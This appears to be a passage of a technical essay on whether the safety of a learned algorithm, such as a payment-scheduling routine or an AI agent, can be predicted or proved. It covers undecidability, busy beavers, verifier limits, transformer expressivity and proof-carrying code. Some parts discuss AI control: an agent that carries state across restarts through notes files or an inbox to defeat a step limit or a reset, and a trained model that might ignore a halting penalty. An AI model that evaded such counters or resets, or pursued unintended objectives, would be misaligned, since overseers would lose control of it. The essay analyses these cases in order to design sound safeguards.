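Such programs can be quite small. Researchers measure them by the number of states in a Turing machine, where each state has one instruction for each of the two symbols the machine can read. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built the first explicit example, with 7,910 states, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. To show that it never halts, they had to assume an axiom beyond ZFC. Soon afterwards, Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* that Stefan O'Rear had written a program that searches directly for a contradiction, which removes the need for that axiom. Aaronson expected it to produce a machine with 6,000 to 7,000 states.

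O'Rear's finished machine had 1,919 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced this to 432. The record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, twice with the help of ChatGPT, and Vladimir Reshetnikov now holds it with a 215-state machine. That machine has at most 430 instructions, so a scheduling routine with millions of numbers is not too small to contain something equally intractable.

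This also shows that the table of verdicts would be of little use. A correct table exists for all machines with 215 states, because there are finitely many of them, but ZFC cannot prove every entry in it.

CSER claimed that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is true of all the record holders, which people built for that purpose, but it may not be true of every such program. Mathematicians have settled the behaviour of all machines with up to five states. The smallest machine whose behaviour can't be settled has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson conjectures that it has 20 or fewer. If so, a very short program could be unpredictable in principle without anyone having intended it.

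None of this makes the program unsafe, or even suspicious. If a routine sends $12,000 only when it finds a contradiction in ZFC, a sensible owner might accept it, because nearly all mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent. If it is, a short proof shows that the routine never sends the money. "Unprovable" always means unprovable from particular axioms, and people can sometimes justify adding another one. There is also no evidence that training on invoices produces searches of this kind. A more likely problem is that a proof exists but is too long for anyone to find, and Turing's theorem cannot be used to determine whether that is the case here.

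### Can a verifier be both trustworthy and as good as a person?

A recent theorem sounds as if it confirms the pessimists' conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) at the same time. They use all three terms in a special sense:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
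- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human can provably solve a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The basic proof uses the same construction as the routine that runs a verifier on its own text and pays only if the verdict is "safe". A system $A$ judges whether programs halt, and always finishes. A program $G$ loops forever if $A$ answers that $G$ always halts, and halts otherwise. If $A$ never makes a false claim, $G$ halts, but $A$ can never answer that it does. Anyone who trusts $A$ can follow this reasoning and so prove that $G$ halts. To cover systems that answer at random or may never finish, Panigrahy and Sharan use a more elaborate program that checks a written record of $A$'s computation instead of running $A$.

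Who can know the answer now depends on trust in $A$. A person who doesn't trust $A$ has no proof that $G$ halts, and a person who trusts it mistakenly may "prove" something false.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety covers only what a system claims, not what it does. A routine that drains the bank account without making any claims would count as safe, and so would a verifier that answers "don't know" to everything. But a routine that never pays anyone and reports a wrong total would be unsafe. The published version of the paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, changes "safe" to "accurate" and "AGI" to "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better.

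The published version also has a theorem about programs that enter harmful states, which is closer to the owner's question. If a verifier always finishes, does nothing harmful itself, and is both accurate and trusted, then there is a program that a person can prove harmless but the verifier cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a similar limit holds when the verifier gives probabilities. Even if these only have to be within 0.25 of the truth, the verifier must abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

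The theorem shows that one verifier cannot do everything its users can. It does not support the claim that nobody can know whether a particular program is safe, because in each of its examples somebody does know. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They speculate that programs which call the system judging them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

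### Would it be enough to know the system's goals?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that knowing a system's goals can't replace predicting where its behaviour will lead. If they are right, the owner can't avoid prediction by finding out what her routine's goals are. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, illustrates the idea they reject. Nobody can foresee its next move, but it may be enough to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. They reply that we don't have to predict every act, but we do have to predict whether the acts will lead to acceptable outcomes.

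Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish three things that a goal might be. It might be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say a rabbit wants carrots because it usually eats them. We would then have to know how the system behaves before we could know its goal. It might instead be something the system has learned in training, but then we can't be sure what it has learned. In their example, a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth may start painting the ground once it has access to red paint outside the labyrinth, because it learned to prefer red. Finally, engineers might write the goal directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but they see no sign that anyone will be able to build highly capable systems this way.

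They concede too much here, because a known goal helps only if we can also tell whether pursuing it will ever involve the forbidden act. If a program sends $12,000 when Pólya's pattern fails, anyone can read that goal in its code, but the reader still has to work out whether the pattern ever fails.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give an argument about individual systems that does not use Turing's theorem. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple method could predict whether the system will act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such method can exist.

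They describe their starting assumption as an intuition, not something they can prove, and accept that the argument does not rule out merely probable predictions. People often make these about themselves, for example when they expect not to have ice cream for dinner. The argument also does not cover guarantees that hold whatever the system decides, such as a spending limit enforced by payment code that refuses every order above it.

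## Does a limit on running time remove the difficulty?

A common reply to worries about whether a language model will halt is that an operator can cut it off. The model writes text one piece, or token, at a time, and the software running it can stop it after, say, a million tokens, whether or not it has finished. Every run then ends, so nobody has to predict whether it will.

This is right about halting, and a fixed limit also makes the owner's question decidable. Suppose the scheduling routine never runs for more than $t$ steps. In that time it can read at most $t$ symbols of its input, so the input can affect it in only finitely many ways. A checker can always finish with the right answer by disconnecting a copy of the routine from the bank, running it for up to $t$ steps on each combination of symbols it could read, and seeing whether it ever issues a forbidden payment order.

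A limit on running time doesn't remove the difficulty if the limit grows with the input. The software for Englert and colleagues' railway switch finishes quickly on every input, but there is always a longer input left to try.

Even with a fixed limit, trying every input is rarely practical. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, a limit of 300 steps allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But if the owner knows exactly which invoices the routine will get, she needs to rehearse only one run, which takes about $t$ steps.

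### Can a predictor be faster than the run?

The bounded halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input within $t$ steps. Running the program for $t$ steps always gives the answer, but checking a ten-year run this way takes about ten years on the same computer, so a faster method would be useful.

Suppose somebody sells her a predictor $P$. It takes the text of a program and a number $t$, and correctly reports whether the program will send a forbidden payment within its first $t$ steps. It needs only $t/2$ steps to do this, whatever the program. A programmer could then write a routine that contains the number $t$ and a copy of $P$, and does the following:

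1. It runs $P$ on the routine's own text and the number $t$.
2. If $P$ returns "will pay", the routine stops without paying anyone.
3. If $P$ returns "won't pay", the routine immediately sends 12,000 dollars to a stranger.

The prediction takes $t/2$ steps, and the routine needs only a few more to assemble its own text and send the money. If $t$ is large, all of this is over before step $t$, so the prediction is wrong whichever it is. The argument works equally well with $0.9t$ or any other fixed fraction of $t$ below the whole. A predictor that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take almost as many steps as the run itself. (Steps are not seconds, so the owner can still finish a rehearsal early by using a faster computer.)

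Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. Write $\mathrm{DTIME}(f(n))$ for the set of yes-or-no questions that some procedure can answer within about $f(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$. In its modern form, the theorem states that for any ordinary function $g$,

$$\text{if } g(n) \text{ grows faster than } f(n)\log f(n), \text{ then } \mathrm{DTIME}(f(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{DTIME}(g(n)).$$

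So more time always makes more questions answerable. For example, some questions can be answered in about $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$. The logarithm appears because a single program that can simulate every other program needs somewhat more than $t$ steps to simulate $t$ steps.

If the time limit $t$ is written in ordinary digits, the bounded halting problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the set of problems that some procedure can solve within $2^{p(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ is a polynomial such as $n^2$. Bounded halting belongs to this set because a procedure can simulate the program for $t$ steps, and $t$ is at most exponential in its number of digits. For example, a limit of a million takes seven digits and a limit of ten million takes eight, so the extra digit makes the simulation ten times longer.

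"Complete" means that we can quickly translate any question in EXPTIME into a bounded halting question. We take a procedure that answers the original question, alter it so that it halts only when the answer is yes, and ask whether it halts within $2^{p(n)}$ steps. Writing that number takes only about $p(n)$ binary digits. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some questions in EXPTIME need more than polynomial time, so bounded halting does too.

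Testing a model in advance for a million tokens on one known input still takes little compute. Some programs can also still be predicted without running them in full. For example, if a program counts to a trillion and then pays a stranger, anyone who reads it can predict the payment in a few seconds.

### Busy beavers

The busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how long a small program can run before it stops. The busy beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

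In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out another five-state machine that runs longer before halting. A year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody ever would. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof that $S(5)$, the most steps a five-state machine can take before halting, is 47,176,870. An online collaboration completed the proof in spring 2024 using Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

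Marxen and Buntrock's five-state machine has at most ten instructions. Suppose a routine simulates it and sends $12,000 to a stranger when the machine halts. A test that covers the first 40 million simulated steps will show no transfer, and neither will any other test that stops before the machine halts.

A slightly longer test would be conclusive, however, because any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt. Choosing such a time limit for programs of every size would require a procedure that computes $S(n)$ for every $n$. That procedure would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

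Even where a suitable limit exists, it quickly becomes useless in practice. The six-state Turing machine that currently holds the record halts after more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$ steps. This number is a tower of powers of two, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could run the machine to the end. People proved that it halts by working out what it does without going through every step, so a proof about an individual program can be shorter than its run by an arbitrarily large margin.

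Machines with more states can encode famous open problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. If we knew $S(25)$, we could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. Finding this time limit is therefore at least as hard as settling the conjecture.

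The five-state proof also gives some evidence about how hard it is to analyse programs that nobody designed. The collaboration found these machines by listing them, and after leaving out redundant ones it had 181,385,789 to settle. General-purpose programs called deciders settled all but 13, and contributors wrote individual proofs that those 13 never halt. One of these proofs is almost 7,000 lines of Coq. Another of the 13 machines enters an endless loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps. A computer running a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{27}$.

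It is encouraging that only 13 machines needed individual attention, but a machine with ten instructions is far smaller than a model with a few million trained numbers. Whether some six-state machines halt is already an open question, and Blanchard and colleagues believe it is mathematically hard.

### One kilobyte of memory

Turing machines have unlimited tape, but real computers have limited memory. A machine with $M$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^M$ states, if we count its place in the instructions as part of the memory. If it receives no new input, then within $2^M$ steps it either halts or returns to an earlier state, which puts it in an endless loop. We can therefore decide whether such a machine halts by running it for $2^M$ steps, because if it hasn't halted by then, it never will.

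A kilobyte is 8,192 bits, enough to store about half a page of text. A machine with that much memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$, so nobody could check them all. The question is still decidable if the machine receives new input, but the check is more complicated. A repeated state no longer means the machine is in a loop, because the next invoice may be different. The checker instead has to work out which states can follow which, given every possible invoice, and look for a path to a forbidden payment.

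A program can use its kilobyte of memory as a counter, adding one at a time, and send $12,000 when every bit is 1. No test will ever run long enough to reach the payment, but a programmer can find it by reading a few lines of code. With limited memory, it is decidable in principle whether a program will ever behave unsafely, but finding the answer in practice still depends on understanding the program.

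### How much can a transformer compute?

Most current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. The work in one pass depends on the length of the text but not on the difficulty of the question, so a pass cannot go into an endless loop.

A single pass through a transformer is also limited in what it can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results that compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. If the precision of the numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits for these problems have a fixed depth, so their longest chain of operations doesn't grow with the input. If the precision is fixed, one pass can't even determine, for inputs of every length,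 whether most of the symbols are 1.

Generating text adds computing power, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass and the model can use it as scratch paper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it adds. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by generating $t(n)$ tokens before answering, for an input of length $n$. They prove that

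$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2),$$

where $\mathrm{TIME}$ refers to the running time of a Turing machine and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. In other words, $t$ tokens are enough to carry out $t$ steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can reproduce $t$ tokens in roughly $t^2+n^2$ steps. If the number of tokens may grow as any polynomial in $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

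A transformer has no tape, so to carry out a Turing machine's steps it records in its tokens each symbol the machine writes and each move it makes. It finds the symbol at the current position by adding up the moves, locating the machine's last visit to that position, and reading the symbol written then. The limit on prediction therefore also applies to these idealised transformers. A general method that predicted $t$ tokens in far fewer than $t$ steps would also predict Turing machines that fast, which the argument about $P$ rules out.

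The construction needs slightly unusual forms of attention and normalisation (the rescaling of numbers between layers), and precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) had already shown that transformers are Turing complete without external memory, meaning that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that computes the same thing. But the proofs let something grow that is fixed in a real model, so they don't show that any chatbot could run any program.

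*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) sorts these proofs by their assumptions about precision and the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) needs the fewest such assumptions. Its proof keeps the number of bits in the model constant and lets only the window grow.

| | Context window | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
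| Pérez and colleagues | Grows with the input and the run | Unlimited | Turing complete |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows with the input and the run | Grows with the logarithm of both | $t$ tokens carry out $t$ steps |
| Li and Wang | Grows with the memory that the computation needs | Fixed | Turing complete |
| Cui and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Depends on the software that manages the text |

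A 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues covers softmax attention, the kind that real models use. Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as assuming logarithmic precision, but Cui and colleagues list it as assuming unlimited precision.

Li and Wang's window has to match the memory that a computation needs, not its running time, so a short window does not guarantee a short computation. The kilobyte counter, for example, runs for far longer than its memory would suggest. Li and Wang also cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that a Turing machine can reproduce any run of $t$ steps using memory of only about $\sqrt{t \log t}$.

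A real model with a fixed window and no external memory has finitely many states, so if it chooses each token by a fixed rule, it will eventually stop or repeat itself. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ ways to fill a window of 256,000 tokens, so waiting for a repetition is not a practical way to find out what the model will do. These proofs also use transformer parameters chosen by hand. Cui and colleagues point out that the proofs don't show that a model could learn such a computation in training or carry it out reliably.

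### One pass, but any input

Undecidability can arise even when a network makes only one pass and always stops. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, transformers that read a whole input and then accept or reject it. They asked whether a given encoder accepts any input at all. If "accept" means ordering a forbidden payment, this is the owner's question about a network that can't run for long.

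For a type of encoder that theorists often study, the question is undecidable. The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types, rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The puzzle has a solution if some triangular arrangement, of any size, obeys the rules. No procedure can determine whether a solution exists for every puzzle, because rows of tiles can record the successive states of a computation.

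Sälzer and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into an encoder. The encoder takes an arrangement of tiles as a string, computes each tile's row and column, uses attention to find its neighbours, and accepts if every rule holds. It accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a procedure that could decide whether any given encoder accepts some input could also decide whether any such puzzle is solvable.

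This requires attention that selects only the highest-scoring positions, and an encoding that gives the network each tile's exact position. The question stays undecidable if precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Sälzer and colleagues do not know whether the result also holds for softmax attention.

The question becomes decidable if the length of the input has a fixed limit. How hard it then is depends, as with bounded halting, on how the question states the limit:

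- If the limit is given in tally marks, so that a limit of a thousand takes a thousand marks, the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm that a suggested input triggers the payment, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input quickly.
- If the limit is given in binary digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time.

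Fixed precision also makes the question decidable, even with no limit on input length. If a fixed-precision encoder uses position codes that eventually repeat and accepts any input at all, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the network. Any longer input contains stretches that can be cut without changing whether the encoder accepts it, because the difference between the two versions is lost at limited precision. The search is therefore finite, but it can still take far too long to carry out. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard when the position codes may be arbitrary, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem in NEXPTIME.

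### Many short runs can make one long run

A limit on running time usually applies to one call of the model, but an agent often runs the model in a loop that may never end, even though each call does. The loop calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, saves some notes and calls it again.

Suppose the firm's agent restarts every morning and has to stop after a fixed amount of work. It checks Pólya's pattern for a million numbers a day and saves the last number to a file so it can continue from there the next morning. If it sends $12,000 to a stranger when the pattern fails, it will do so on day 907, after almost two and a half years of runs that all halted on time with clean logs. Because the file carries the agent's progress from each run to the next, the daily runs should be treated as a single 907-day run when assessing safety.

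Cui and colleagues analyse what such arrangements can compute when the model's window and precision are fixed. The result depends on the software that decides which text the model receives at each step:

- **Summaries.** Many coding agents replace earlier text with a short summary when the window is nearly full. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the system never holds more than one windowful of text besides the input it has yet to read. It therefore has constant memory, and it can't even check whether an addition is correct for numbers of every length.
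- **A queue.** The model reads from the front of a long string and adds each new token at the end. The system then has as much power as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.
- **A memory that the model can read and change.** The system can do anything a Turing machine can do. Cui and colleagues take this from work by Dale Schuurmans in 2023, and note that he supported it by experiments with a real language model, not by a constructive proof.

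If the surrounding software can also run programs that the model writes, the system is Turing complete regardless of the model. Adding a notes file can therefore matter more than using a larger model, because a system that would eventually have to repeat itself can then keep running without repeating, as long as there is room on the disk.

To limit the whole computation, the owner needs to count steps across all sessions and keep the count where the agent can't reset it. Or, before each new session, she can erase everything the agent has written. That is harder than deleting one file, because an agent that sends email could leave notes in its own inbox, and the bank's list of past payments is also a record. A sudden cut-off can also lead the agent to pay an invoice twice, if it comes after the agent has sent the payment but before it has recorded it.

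### A requirement to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building every AI model so that it is certain to halt. They set aside the problem of stating what people want by assuming that somebody has already written a judge, $J(i,o)$, which returns "true" if the output $o$ is acceptable for the input $i$. They call a model aligned if the judge returns "true" for its outputs on all inputs.

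They first argue that no verifier can decide for every model whether it is aligned. They use a model that does the opposite of the verifier's verdict, as Cohen's virus did, and a reduction from the halting problem. In the reduction, a new model simulates some program $M$ and behaves in an aligned way if $M$ halts. If $M$ never halts, they count the new model as not aligned.

That last step depends on whether a model that never answers counts as aligned. If "aligned" means giving an acceptable output for every input, a silent model is not aligned, and the proof works as written. If it means never giving an unacceptable output, a silent model is aligned, and the new model should be built to misbehave when $M$ halts. Alignment is undecidable under either definition, but only the second fits the owner's spending limit, because a routine that never issues an order never overspends.

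Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build models from parts already proven to have the desired property, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models afterwards. They start with a finite set of models that have the property and operations that preserve it. Any model built from these in finitely many steps also has the property, so developers can build infinitely many proven models. For example, additions, multiplications and the other standard operations in a neural network all finish, so any network that combines a fixed number of them finishes too. Similarly, if a network is meant to output a probability, a final operation that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees that the output is in that range, whatever the earlier layers compute.

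The method depends on finding operations that preserve the property, which is harder for spending than for halting. A developer might prove that each of two payment routines never spends more than $10,000. If each then spends $6,000 from the same account, together they break the firm's $10,000 limit. To combine them, the developer would have to divide the budget between them and prove that each keeps to its share.

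Melo and colleagues explain that loops are the operation that fails to preserve halting. A model that writes until it produces an end-of-text token might never produce one, and an agent runs the model inside a second loop. To lengthen the runs of a reasoning model called s1, its developers use software that suppresses the closing token when the model is about to finish its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". To restore halting, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that forces the model into a final state after a set number of steps.

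They also suggest a penalty for running too long. The system would maximise

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that keeps rising with time $t$ and eventually exceeds every possible reward. They describe this as a guarantee of halting, but it holds only if the system actually maximises $U$ and can improve its score by stopping. Their paper begins with the worry that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its developers specified. Such a model might ignore the penalty, whereas an external counter would still stop it.

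Melo and colleagues anticipate the objection that real computers have finite memory, so everything about them is already decidable. They reply that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need checking by a still larger one, and so on. This exaggerates the memory needed. To decide whether a machine with $M$ bits halts without further input, one can simulate it alongside an $M$-bit counter, which takes little more than twice the memory. Time is the real obstacle, and they recommend keeping the number of possibilities near $2^{80}$ instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Even then, a million computers that each checked a billion possibilities a second would need about 38 years.

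A more serious problem is their claim that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. The railway software and Sälzer and colleagues' encoders always halt, yet in both cases no procedure can always tell whether some input leads to the forbidden result. The claim is correct if input length is also limited, as in their own example of a network with $L$ input bits, where a checker can try all $2^L$ inputs. A requirement to halt therefore needs to come with a limit on input length, and even then the question may take too much computation to answer.

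Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make a model aligned. A routine can overspend and then halt, and a judge that examined only its final output would miss the overspending. The harm may also continue after the routine halts, for example through a standing order that it set up at the bank in its last step.

They have an answer to this if every payment order counts as an output. They propose running the judge on each output and replacing anything it rejects with a harmless default. They present this as a method for models that are certain to halt, but the spending limit works even without that certainty. If the network never finishes an order, no order reaches the judge or the bank, and no money leaves the firm.

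A time limit can be more useful when harm builds up gradually. Melo and colleagues compare an AI system that doesn't stop when it should with the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods. No single bucket does much damage, so stopping the broom early would have prevented the flood. Likewise, if the firm's payment code accepts at most one order per step and refuses any order above $5, a limit of 2,000 steps across all sessions keeps total spending within $10,000. The proof doesn't require any prediction about the routine, but it relies on the cap on each order as much as on the time limit.

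## Can the algorithm be built or chosen so that its safety can be proved?

A proof that a program never overspends can take a few lines even if the program runs for ever, so the firm doesn't need a time limit to enforce its spending rule. Suppose the payment code keeps a running total called *spent*, which starts at 0. When the scheduling routine proposes a payment of $p$ dollars, the code checks whether

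$$\mathit{spent}+p\le L,$$

where $L$ is the limit. If so, it adds $p$ to *spent* and sends the payment. If not, it does nothing. The proof that *spent* never exceeds $L$ has two parts:

1. At the start, *spent* is 0, which is at most $L$.
2. If *spent* is at most $L$ before a step, it is also at most $L$ after it. Either the code refuses the payment and *spent* stays the same, or the new total is $\mathit{spent}+p$, which the code has just compared with $L$.

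The statement therefore holds after one step, then after two, and so on for every later step. It is an invariant, like the bounds on Lamport's buffer. The proof does not depend on how the routine chooses its payments, so even if the routine checks Pólya's pattern and eventually orders a $12,000 payment to a stranger, the code will reject the order.

The owner's rule is about money leaving the account, but the code checks a number in memory. Suppose the firm has really spent $9,000 but *spent* holds 2,000. The real total is within the limit, yet the code would approve a payment of $5,000 and take the real total to $14,000. So "the real total is within the limit" is not an invariant on its own. The proof needs the stronger statement that *spent* equals the real total and is within the limit. This stays true only if nothing except the payment code can change *spent*, so the proof fails if the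 learned routine can write to the same part of memory.

Much of the work in proving a program safe is finding a strong enough statement. Every safe program has one, "the program is in a state that it can reach from its start", but this helps only if somebody can work out which states those are. For the 25-state machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture, working that out is as hard as settling the conjecture.

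### Rejecting whatever is unproved

Since no sound verifier is complete, the owner has to risk either accepting an unsafe routine or rejecting a safe one. Accepting an unsafe routine is much worse, because it may empty the account, while rejecting a safe one leaves the firm paying invoices in the order they come, as it did before. When deciding whether to integrate a routine, she can therefore treat "undetermined" as a refusal. The same policy would be dangerous for an autopilot in mid-flight, where switching the system off could be worse than leaving it on.

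She might, for example, reject a routine that stays within the limit only because it learned from years in which the firm never spent more than $8,000. The routine may never overspend, but nobody can prove that from its numbers.

For a spending limit, she can recover such a routine by adding the check against *spent*. If the original routine would never overspend, the check never blocks a payment, so the modified routine makes the same payments. Every safe routine therefore has an equivalent with a short safety proof.

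This works because code can check whether a payment is too large before sending it. No such check exists for "never pay a fraudulent invoice". Even a routine that had become very good at spotting fraud would fail the verifier, because nobody could specify what the verifier should check. People often use machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify in this way, so a strict policy is most restrictive where training is most useful.

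### Does a demand for speed make things worse?

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where "tractable" means that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. A verifier can have any two of these properties. For example, it can be sound and complete but sometimes take exponential time, while one that accepts everything is fast and complete but unsound. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. Its proofs have several problems.

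Agarwal states as a theorem that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable for any non-trivial property of the function that a network computes. Agarwal's reason is that verification is NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass an input through their layers once, and undecidable for systems as powerful as a Turing machine. The conclusion is right for many properties of feedforward networks if NP-hard problems have no fast general method, as most computer scientists believe. But some non-trivial properties are easy to check. For example, a single pass shows whether the output for input 0 is positive.

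Agarwal's other theorem states that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it can try only finitely many inputs. In the example, a network outputs 1 when its input $x$ is greater than a stored number $\theta$, and it counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. If no test input falls between 0.04 and 0.06, networks with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ will pass and fail the same tests. However, this proof covers only verifiers that test a network from outside, and under Agarwal's own definition the verifier has the network itself. It can therefore read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast.

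Agarwal also claims that this second obstacle would remain even if fast methods existed for all NP problems, but this is wrong for a verifier that can read the network. The verifier could use those methods to settle the hard questions about feedforward networks without trying inputs one at a time.

The first theorem is enough to establish the three-way conflict for properties that really are NP-hard. An experiment in the paper adds little support. Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square, and a fast, sound verifier could confirm this for 49 per cent of the square but not for all of it. But the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false on the full square.

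### What a learned algorithm would have to supply

Programmers have several established ways to prove that ordinary code lacks an unwanted behaviour. One is to write the code in a language that makes the behaviour impossible. For example, some languages limit each loop to a number of rounds set before it starts, so every program halts.

A language whose programs all halt can't express every program that always halts. For example, it can't express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language when given its text. If it could, a programmer could use the interpreter to write a program that would lead to a contradiction when run on its own text, as in the halting argument.

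Similarly, if a language's only payment instruction includes the check against *spent*, every program in the language stays within the limit. Melo and colleagues' proposal to build models only from proven parts follows the same principle. To give a learned algorithm this kind of guarantee, training would have to search only among programs in the restricted language. A single pass through a neural network already meets the ban on open-ended loops.

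Abstract interpretation works on programs in ordinary programming languages. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes it as a theory of sound approximation that can establish properties of a program without running it. The analysis uses sets of possible values, and each set must contain every value that could occur.

Suppose a routine splits an invoice of up to 2,000 dollars into two payments, 60 per cent now and the remainder later. A tool that uses intervals works as follows:

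- The invoice is between 0 and 2,000.
- The payment now is between 0 and 1,200.
- The remainder is the invoice minus the payment now, so it is between −1,200 and 2,000.
- The two payments together are between −1,200 and 3,200.

The true total is the amount of the invoice, so it never exceeds 2,000 dollars. The interval is sound because it contains every possible total, but it would cause a false alarm if the limit were 2,500 dollars. A zonotope, a more precise kind of set, avoids this by representing the invoice as $1000+1000\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1. The payments become $600+600\varepsilon$ and $400+400\varepsilon$, and their sum is $1000+1000\varepsilon$, which is at most 2,000. Both payments use the same $\varepsilon$ because they depend on the same invoice.

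If a program loops forever, the tool enlarges the set of possible states until another step adds nothing new. The tool finds this set, called an invariant, without human help. From a learned algorithm, it needs only the numbers and the operations that combine them. But the tool must also have a sound rule for every operation, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that each new kind of set or property may need new rules.

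George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, requires whoever supplies a program to prove that it is safe. The firm that will run the program publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The firm's checker works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks every step. The firm doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how anyone found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the checker accepts it only if the proof still holds for the altered version, which then obeys the policy too. The firm does have to trust the checker and write the right policy.

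Training doesn't produce a safety proof, so someone has to write one for each new routine. Writing such proofs has taken experts a great deal of effort, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives this as the reason formal verification remains rare in production software. A system that must prove things about its own successors faces a further difficulty.

Language models could take over some of this work. In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggests letting an untrusted AI system supply a design together with a proof, which a trusted checker can verify with little computation. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, models often gave the right verdict on a program without valid evidence. Under Omohundro's arrangement, a sound checker would reject any verdict that came without a valid proof,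 even a correct one.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes another approach in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group used an automated method to turn the algorithm inside a network into a Python program. They then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof covers only the extracted program, so to benefit from it, a firm would have to run that program instead of the network, or prove separately that the two always agree.

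### Proofs about trained networks

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes such a network produce a forbidden output. Once we know which units return 0, the rest of the calculation is linear, and checking for a bad input is easy. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations, and no known method always avoids searching a huge number of them.

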